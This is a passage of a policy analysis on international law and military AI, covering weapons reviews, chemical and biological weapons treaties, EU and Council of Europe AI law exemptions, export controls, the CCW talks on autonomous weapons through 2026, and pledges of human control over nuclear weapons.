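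Goussac and Liivoja see national reviews as a confidence-building measure in the meantime. A state could explain when it reviews its systems and against which standards, without revealing the results. This would help a little, because a rival would learn that a procedure exists, but not whether the lawyers had applied it honestly to a particular drone. Article 36 therefore legally binds its parties but can barely be enforced.

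Protocol I does not bind several important military powers. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Israel review weapons as a matter of policy, but the United States expressly denies that customary law requires these reviews. Goussac and Liivoja find another basis for a duty to review in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for IHL. They argue that an army that fields AI without checking whether it can use the AI lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan accepts that Article 1 creates a duty to review, but a narrower one that would require a state to check a weapon only before fielding it, and only against IHL.

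### A toxic agent designed by a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, both define what they ban by its purpose. Under the chemical treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The ban therefore already covers molecules that nobody has ever made. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the treaty's lists of chemicals. The treaty still prohibited the attack, and its parties added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

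The two treaties differ mainly in how parties can check on each other.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **What it bans** | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless for permitted purposes | Biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification |
| **Declarations** | Compulsory for listed chemicals and many chemical plants | Yearly reports, as a political commitment |
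| **Inspectors** | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None |
| **If one party suspects another** | It can demand an inspection of any site | It can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council |

Suppose a military laboratory in state C asks a model for molecules that are as deadly as a nerve agent and that existing detectors would miss. This is realistic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the model produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

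The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids C to develop chemical weapons under any circumstances. If C wants a weapon, it arguably breaks the treaty while the work is still on a computer, but the text does not define "develop", and C's lawyers could say that a list of molecules is not yet a weapon. A better defence is that the treaty permits protective work, so C can claim that it is predicting new threats in order to build better detectors. The files might look the same in either case. The OPCW advisory group report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recognises that the same tools could help inspectors anticipate unknown agents and help others design them with less time and expertise.

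The routine checks would probably miss C's project. They focus on listed chemicals and large plants, and C's molecule is not on a list. A plant has to declare unlisted organic chemicals only if it makes more than 30 or 200 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical, and C needs only a few kilograms for its tests. The treaty also does not require C to declare what it runs on its computers.

Another party could demand a challenge inspection of the laboratory, but it would need to know where to look. C would have no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council could block the request only by a three-quarters vote. No party made such a request in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors could take samples, but C would be entitled to shield sensitive equipment and data that it considered unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW report adds that automated laboratories, which need fewer skilled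 people and allow remote work, could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme. It also proposes using AI to find inconsistencies in declarations, but this would help only if C had declared something relevant.

C therefore has most to fear from a defector, a foreign intelligence service or, if it uses the agent, investigators who collect samples from the victims. The consequences of being caught can be real but limited. In 2021 the treaty's parties suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. They can also refer a case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

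If the model designs a virus instead, the biological treaty applies. It forbids C to develop the virus as a weapon, but C faces no inspections, and another party can do little except ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack, but nobody has a standing right to examine C's laboratory beforehand. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The dangers of a treaty without verification were already known, because the Soviet Union had run a huge secret weapons programme after joining, and the West had learned its scale largely from defectors. If the model designs a toxin, a poison of the kind that living things produce, both treaties apply and C can face a challenge inspection.

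In February 2024 the IAP, a global network of science academies, brought together 38 experts from 32 countries for a trial meeting on AI, to test a possible scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. The experts called for continuous monitoring of trends in AI. Such a body could advise governments on what AI models make possible, but it could not inspect laboratories.

### Laws written for AI

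The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The parties must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and matters "relating to national defence" are outside its scope altogether.

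Activities exempted on national security grounds must still be consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A summary by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, attaches this condition to defence, but the convention includes it only in the national security clause and adds nothing to the law that already applies to defence.

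As of late October 2026, the convention was not yet in force. Twenty states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. China and Russia had not signed. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states.

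The EU's AI Act (2024) is already law and binds companies and public bodies directly. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers other uses of the same technology. If a company sells an image-recognition system to both an army and a border police force, the Act covers the police version. It also applies if a police force borrows a military system for ordinary law enforcement.

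One reason for these exemptions is a lack of authority. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The law firm ARROWS's *Legal aspects of the development of weapon systems with artificial intelligence* makes the same point about EU defence policy. Another reason, given in the AI Act's preamble, is that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. An open regulatory process could also expose military secrets, and rivals outside the treaty would not face the same burden.

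Critics such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law object that blanket exemptions let a government avoid scrutiny by calling its surveillance a national security matter. They can point to a 2020 case brought by the privacy group La Quadrature du Net, in which the EU's highest court held that a state is not exempt from EU law merely because it invokes national security. But that case concerned orders to telecoms companies, and the court left states more freedom to carry out surveillance themselves.

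The critics have the better argument about peacetime. If an intelligence agency uses a model to decide which residents are potential terrorists, IHL does not apply, because there is no armed conflict. The AI Act does not apply either if the system serves only national security, and the convention would let the government opt out. That leaves only general human rights law and national legislation. The exemptions matter less on the battlefield, because IHL already governs attacks. New battlefield rules would have to come from other processes, such as the long-running talks on autonomous weapons.

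### Export controls

Governments have been quicker to restrict what their own companies sell to rivals. A company that breaks export controls can face fines or criminal charges. But the controls are domestic law, so if the United States grants an exception or China removes an item from its control list, the other country cannot claim a breach.

States coordinate export controls voluntarily through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its 42 participating states agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. The arrangement is a political commitment, and each government makes its own export licensing decisions. Participants change the lists by consensus, so Russia can block changes, and China does not participate. Partly for these reasons, the United States built its controls on advanced AI chips outside the arrangement. Trade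 law also has a security exception. When China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in 2022, the United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to settle questions of national security.

The American controls left a gap because a Chinese laboratory could use Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If that is right, the rule could slow a rival's AI development more than any of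 the treaties above, though it would not make the rival's models safer.

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters have to register sales of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which would cover many of China's best-known models. The draft would restrict companies that deploy a listed model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The American rule instead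 targets remote use of chips.

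## Autonomous weapons and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The longest-running effort to write new battlefield rules for AI concerns autonomous weapons, which states have discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. Once activated, these weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) points out that many military drones don't qualify, because a remote operator may still make every targeting decision, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. The CCW's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and any party can block a decision. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years writing an instrument, but they did not agree on whether it should be legally binding.

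### How the convention adds a protocol

The convention's five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two of them when it joins. To regulate a new kind of weapon, the parties negotiate a further protocol and adopt it by consensus. Each state then decides whether to accept the protocol, which enters into force six months after the twentieth acceptance. A government that dislikes a draft can therefore block it, or let it pass and stay out.

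The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual precedent for restricting autonomous weapons. It counts as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026. It forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. It does not forbid states to develop these lasers or cover accidental blinding by a rangefinder.

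Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, because they could keep all the lasers they relied on. Autonomy is harder to isolate because engineers can add it to almost any drone, missile or boat through software. It is also most useful when an enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator. A ban on one narrow type of autonomous weapon would follow the laser precedent much more closely than general rules on autonomy would. The CCW has also not produced a new protocol since 2003, when it adopted one on explosive remnants of war (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

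### Twelve years of talks

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group is open to all parties and works by consensus. By 2024 it had produced eleven guiding principles and several reports, according to a submission by the United States.

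At the convention's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking these negotiations. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The conference instead asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022) and gave it ten days of meetings.

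In 2023, fourteen delegations, including those of Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine, submitted a draft protocol, which is included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). That November, the parties agreed on a less ambitious mandate. The Group of Governmental Experts was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), which let delegations work on the substance while still disagreeing about whether it would bind them.

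Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Support for negotiations grew quickly towards the end. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states behind a joint call for negotiations in September 2025. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted more than 70 after the March 2026 session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the total at 76 by September 2026, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

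The group nearly failed to agree on a text. On the last day of talks, three diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin). The chair proposed stopping the clock that evening, so the group's report is dated 4 September, although the group finished in the early hours of 5 September.

### Which weapons count

Paragraph 25 of the agreed text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, and the timing. The scope of the description therefore depends on what counts as a "specific" target.

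At one point the draft excluded a weapon only if its users had also determined the moment of engagement. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate over this wording. Israel replied that the essential question was who chose the target. China pointed out that armies had used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that their users never know the exact moment in advance. It said the draft would therefore have covered many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. The United States suggested "timing of attack", which is close to what the group adopted.

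Before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch gave an interpretation of it in a session that the UN transcribed. Under this interpretation, only a weapon's capabilities matter, not its purpose or primary function. A "specific group of targets" is one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. With a class of targets, the system itself decides which objects in the class to identify, select and engage, so a weapon that attacks within a class counts as autonomous.

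A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles until it finds something to hit. Suppose an officer sees five tanks moving down a coast road and orders the munition to strike that formation at six o'clock, and the munition selects one of the five. On the chair's reading, this attack falls outside paragraph 25, even though nobody chose the individual tank. On the same reading, the attack falls inside paragraph 25 if the officer instead orders the munition to destroy any tank it finds within a 20-kilometre square over the next two hours. This is because "tank" is a class and the software determines what belongs to it, including tanks the officer has never seen and perhaps a tractor that looks like one.

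Cases between these two are harder. Suppose the five tanks scatter before the munition arrives and it searches the side roads for them. The officer chose the formation, but the software must then identify which vehicles belonged to it, and it may select a tank from another unit. Or suppose the officer picks three tanks in different parts of the battlefield. Norway argued during the debate that a group had to share a place and a time, which would make the munition autonomous in this case. The chair's wording requires only that the attackers determined the group themselves, so under it the munition seems not to count as autonomous.

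The same munition can also fit the description on one mission and not on the next, because the exclusion depends on what its users decided about a particular attack. A manufacturer cannot avoid paragraph 25 by selling the munition as remotely piloted if it can also find and attack targets without an operator, but an army can invoke the exclusion by saying that it only uses the munition against targets that officers have picked.

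In a passage that the ICRC reproduces, UN experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government used armed drones and loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2 to hunt down retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020. The experts wrote that these munitions could attack without a data link to an operator. Paragraph 25 would cover such an attack if commanders had told the munitions to find military vehicles, but not if they had chosen a particular convoy and the time of the strike, although the wreckage would look the same in both cases.

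The group also argued about the word "lethal". Belgium feared that the word would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to injure, while Greece and Israel wanted to keep it. The compromise describes systems that can kill, and a separate subparagraph includes these systems even when a particular use causes no deaths.

### The agreed rules

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit states from ever using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Nearly all of this restates existing law, and the final text takes the same approach. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC concluded that the group had only confirmed general principles of IHL, without agreeing on specific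 prohibitions or restrictions. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but is not in the final text.

That omission may matter less because existing law might already ban such weapons. The ICRC (2026) argues that if machine learning lets a weapon change how it works after activation, its user may be unable to predict or limit its effects, which could make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. A government that trusts its own test results can reject that argument, but an explicit ban would at least establish unpredictability as the legal criterion.

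The agreed text's provisions on **human control** call on states to operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and to limit each operation's scale, duration, area and types of target. The loitering munition, for example, would be limited to attacking tanks within a fixed square on the map for two hours. States should also be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. The December draft called on them to ensure either that they could switch it off in time or that it could destroy or neutralise itself.

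The rules on testing first require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. States should guard against bias in data and models, and against automation bias. The December draft called for realistic simulations, operator training and legal reviews, with a new legal review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon chooses targets.

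Responsibility for using an autonomous weapon cannot pass to a machine. The December draft required each state to have internal procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations. It did not provide for an outside investigator, so if a munition hit a bus, the army that launched it would investigate the strike.

### What the final text lost

The group cut or narrowed several provisions in its last months. The December draft said that states must take its rules into account in the design, development and use of autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text removes the references to design and development. This matters because engineers determine much of a weapon's behaviour when they choose its sensors and training data, long before an officer gives an order. The group also removed the reference to ethical considerations.

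Human Rights Watch also says the text now refers only to IHL, whereas it previously covered all international law. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch described the result slightly differently, as control and judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. That phrase could leave some room for human rights law during a war. Neither version would cover police attacks on people with autonomous weapons in peacetime.

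The December draft did not contain requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants complained in January 2026 that this previously agreed language was missing. The chair's July draft included all four requirements, in paragraph 39(c), but negotiators removed them again in the final talks. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

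Another limit had already been dropped by July. The December draft asked states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and to use them only against military objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked the group to restore this as a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only temporarily. A munition given its target list in the morning, when a civilian bus is carrying soldiers, might not detect that the bus is carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon.

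### Where the parties stand

The ICRC's main proposal was a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose stored target profiles represent people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk violating IHL, since a wounded or surrendering soldier may look to a sensor much like one who is fighting. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to obtain the weapons. Under this proposal, an army could still use a munition that targets tanks, but not one that searches for human bodies by their heat. The wording closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person.

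Austria wants a protocol with both prohibitions and restrictions. In September it told the other parties that the agreed text fell well below its expectations and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still supported the text as a basis for negotiations, and warned that another mandate only for discussion would resolve nothing. A year earlier it had said that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the talks for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

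Russia accepts that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that human control is important. But it wants each state to choose its own form of control, sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. It wants the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and it opposes moving the subject from this body, where Russia has a veto, to any other.

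The American government also prefers voluntary rules, partly for practical reasons. In 2023 it was concerned that a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it (Breaking Defense, 2023). In November 2026 it added that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is reasonable, since ratification can take decades, but it does not explain why states could not adopt voluntary rules now while negotiating a protocol.

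China's position is less clear. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the states that wanted new law, but China wanted to prohibit only the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop them. In September 2026 China supported further development of the rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Türkiye, where the defence company STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus but attached a detailed statement. Several paragraphs of the agreed text use the word "must", and Türkiye said it understood these to reflect obligations a state already has and to create no new ones. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons. Türkiye also said that its acceptance did not mean the paragraphs reflected customary law, that human control did not require constant direct control, and that states need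 not share source code or training data. It does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument.

The statement would make it harder to argue later that states accepted new law by joining the September consensus. It also shows that the consensus settled little, because Austria and Türkiye agreed to the same words for opposite purposes.

### The vote in New York and the mandate in Geneva

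On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. In 2025, 156 states had backed a milder resolution that asked the CCW's expert group to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiation. Neither resolution was binding. The 2026 resolution did not specify that the instrument should be a treaty, so a vote in favour does not show that a state supports binding rules.

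At their Seventh Review Conference, which began on 16 November, the parties considered several rival mandates, as Løvold and 日本時事新聞 report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a protocol within a year, and said that states should settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations rather than discuss them all again first. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested two years. The United States proposed a five-year process that would report to the next review conference in 2031.

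| | What the group would write | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| **Seven states** | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| **Committee chair** | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **Adopted mandate** | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

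The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a report in The Guardian, Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. American officials said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but the United States would not commit to a treaty. The article describes China and Iran as supportive of a new protocol or open to one. It is inconsistent about Europe, describing European states in general the same way but listing Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law.

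Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Conference president Julien Thöni said the parties therefore agreed on a different verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", while the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives it as "elaborate".

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group will write an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument should set out how the principles and requirements of IHL apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can put them into practice. The group will also consider whether states need to codify or develop the law. It will meet for ten days in 2027, in March and again in August and September. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should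 adopt it as a binding protocol.

The talks have moved forward because the group now has to produce the instrument itself. The 2021 mandate had already used the word "elaborate", but for "possible measures", and the 2023 mandate asked only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

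The mandate requires the group to adopt its recommendation on legal form by consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can block a recommendation for one in 2028 by withholding its agreement, even if it persuades no other state.

### What the consensus rule costs

States can use the consensus rule to block procedure as well as substance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. A year later, the Review Conference could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure, and never formally reviewed how the convention was working. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the conference, Verity Coyle, one of the organisation's directors, accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule.

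A government may block a protocol that it could simply decline to join, because the protocol would also affect states outside it. Allies that joined might refuse to host the weapons or operate beside them, and buyers might cancel orders. Widespread state practice could eventually turn some of the protocol's rules into customary international law. Blocking the text early avoids these effects and the embarrassment of staying outside a treaty that most states have accepted.

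The consensus rule also has benefits. Russia, the United States, China, Israel and India had to agree to the September text, so none of them can easily claim that it reflects only their critics' views. They have now endorsed a common description of the weapons and a list of measures for controlling them. A majority vote would have produced stronger wording, but these governments could have ignored it from the start.

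After twelve years, though, consensus has produced a text that mostly restates existing law, and armies have kept building the weapons. The consensus rule might still be justified if it led the main military powers to accept new limits, but there is little sign of this. Russia and the United States removed limits that most other states had accepted, and both still oppose a treaty.

### The landmine route

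States frustrated with the CCW can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, and they have done so twice. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but would not ban anti-personnel mines outright. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they completed the following year. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW parties failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

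Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also take a draft protocol to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. Supporters of a treaty regulating the arms trade did this successfully in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the finished text. According to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, In den Bosch said in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree.

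The best argument for negotiating outside the Convention is that weapons treaties can influence countries that never join them. The United States stayed out of the mine treaty but hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016. Norway's *1C*, a statement to the same General Assembly committee, adds that annual UN votes show support for such treaties well beyond their membership. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also bind medium-sized powers that build and export drones, and it could give their engineers and investors a clear limit. Negotiators would not have to give up provisions to keep Russia in the talks.

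However, stigma proved weaker when governments felt threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia. They had complied with it for years while Russia remained outside it. Governments in similar positions will be slow to accept a ban on autonomous weapons, which they may think they need even more than mines.

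In 2024 Japan's government said that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons that operate without any human involvement. It wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, with all the relevant countries taking part. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If Japan joined a treaty and these three neighbours did not, it would accept limits that none of them shared.

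Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise than mines. Mines are recognisable, and doctors can identify the injuries they cause. The coast-road munition is the same object whether an officer chose the formation or the software searched for tanks by itself. Outsiders would therefore struggle to document breaches, so a member state could break the treaty with less risk of embarrassment.

This objection is strong against a treaty that regulates human control in general, but weaker against the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Like the mine and laser treaties, that ban would cover a type of weapon, and investigators who captured a munition might find human target profiles in its software. It would also restrict countries such as Finland and Japan less, because they could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, ships and missiles. A treaty limited to this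 ban would probably be worth having even if the main military powers did not join, although it would not restrict their weapons. A wider treaty without them would mainly restrain the states that are already the most careful.

The new mandate does not prevent interested states from starting negotiations on such a treaty while the expert group works. They may hesitate before 2028, because some governments would call it an attack on the CCW and others would ask why they should negotiate the same subject twice. The campaign against mines had an easier choice because the CCW had finished its own text, which clearly fell far short, by the time Canada issued its invitation.

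## Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons than to agree on what human control means for drones. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have pledged that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and India accepts the same principle. These pledges are political commitments, and some cover much more than others. A government that promises only that a person will make the final decision can still have that person rely on software to judge whether an attack is under way.

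### From the satellite to the missile

Militaries could use AI at several points in nuclear command and control. In early warning, satellites detect the heat of rocket motors and radars track approaching objects. AI might pick out a faint or unfamiliar launch from this data sooner than existing software does. In intelligence analysis, it could compare satellite photographs to determine whether a rival has moved its mobile missiles. Decision-support software could suggest responses and estimate how many people each would kill. In communications, AI could route messages around damaged links or check that a launch order is genuine. At the launch stage, it could assign missiles to targets or, in the extreme case, fire them without an order.

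Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final choice. Modern AI differs because it learns from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that there is little nuclear data for it to learn from. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers must rely on test flights, exercises and simulations, and software that does well on those may fail in a crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores a particular threat, and the operators might not notice until the threat appeared.

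RSIS fears that faster software will leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy, and that operators under pressure will be prone to automation bias. In principle, though, a quicker warning gives a leader more time to think.

### The pledges in order

The oldest and broadest of the pledges dates from 2022, when the United States, the United Kingdom and France told a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) that they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They repeated the commitment at the United Nations in October 2025, in a joint statement published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). Because of the word "informing", the pledge covers the warnings and analysis behind a launch order as well as the order itself. But it applies only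 to "critical" actions, which the statement does not define.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, invited China and Russia to make the same promise, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That September, 60 countries endorsed human control over nuclear weapons at a conference on military AI in Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the United States, the United Kingdom and France were the only permanent members of the Security Council to do so.

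China made its pledge on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudent and responsible development of military AI. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. The agreement was the first of its kind between the two countries, whose talks on nuclear arms had stalled.

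The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although some accounts describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. The United States and China remain free to use AI to detect launches, analyse intelligence and draft the options that a president chooses from. The United States had already made a broader commitment in 2022, but China has not made one.

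India's position is close to the Lima wording. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India supports "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He also said that AI in nuclear command and control raised "real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same view in a statement India made earlier that year to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva.

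CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists passage stating that Pakistan has endorsed commitments of this kind. Russia has made no comparable public pledge. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces, by contrast, orders an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would start that strike.

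| | Public position on human control | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Covers informing and executing decisions (2022), and the decision to use (2024) | Against |
| **United Kingdom and France** | Covers informing and executing decisions (2022) | Against |
| **China** | Covers the decision to use (2024) | Abstained |
| **India** | Humans should take the decision to use (2026) | Abstained |
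| **Pakistan** | Reported to have endorsed such commitments | Abstained |
| **Russia** | No comparable pledge | Against |
| **Israel** | None, and it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against |
| **North Korea** | None, and its law provides for automatic retaliation | Against |

### A false alarm

In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds led a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Today, a similar reflection over state B's missile fields could lead state A's new warning software, trained mostly on simulated launches, to report five missiles with 97% confidence. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. After the checks and phone calls, A's president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide, and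 might trust the software's confidence figure and order a launch.

Even a system that scores 97% can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose the software catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on each day is one in 100,000. Over ten million days, there would be 100 attacks. The software would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The share would be higher in a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

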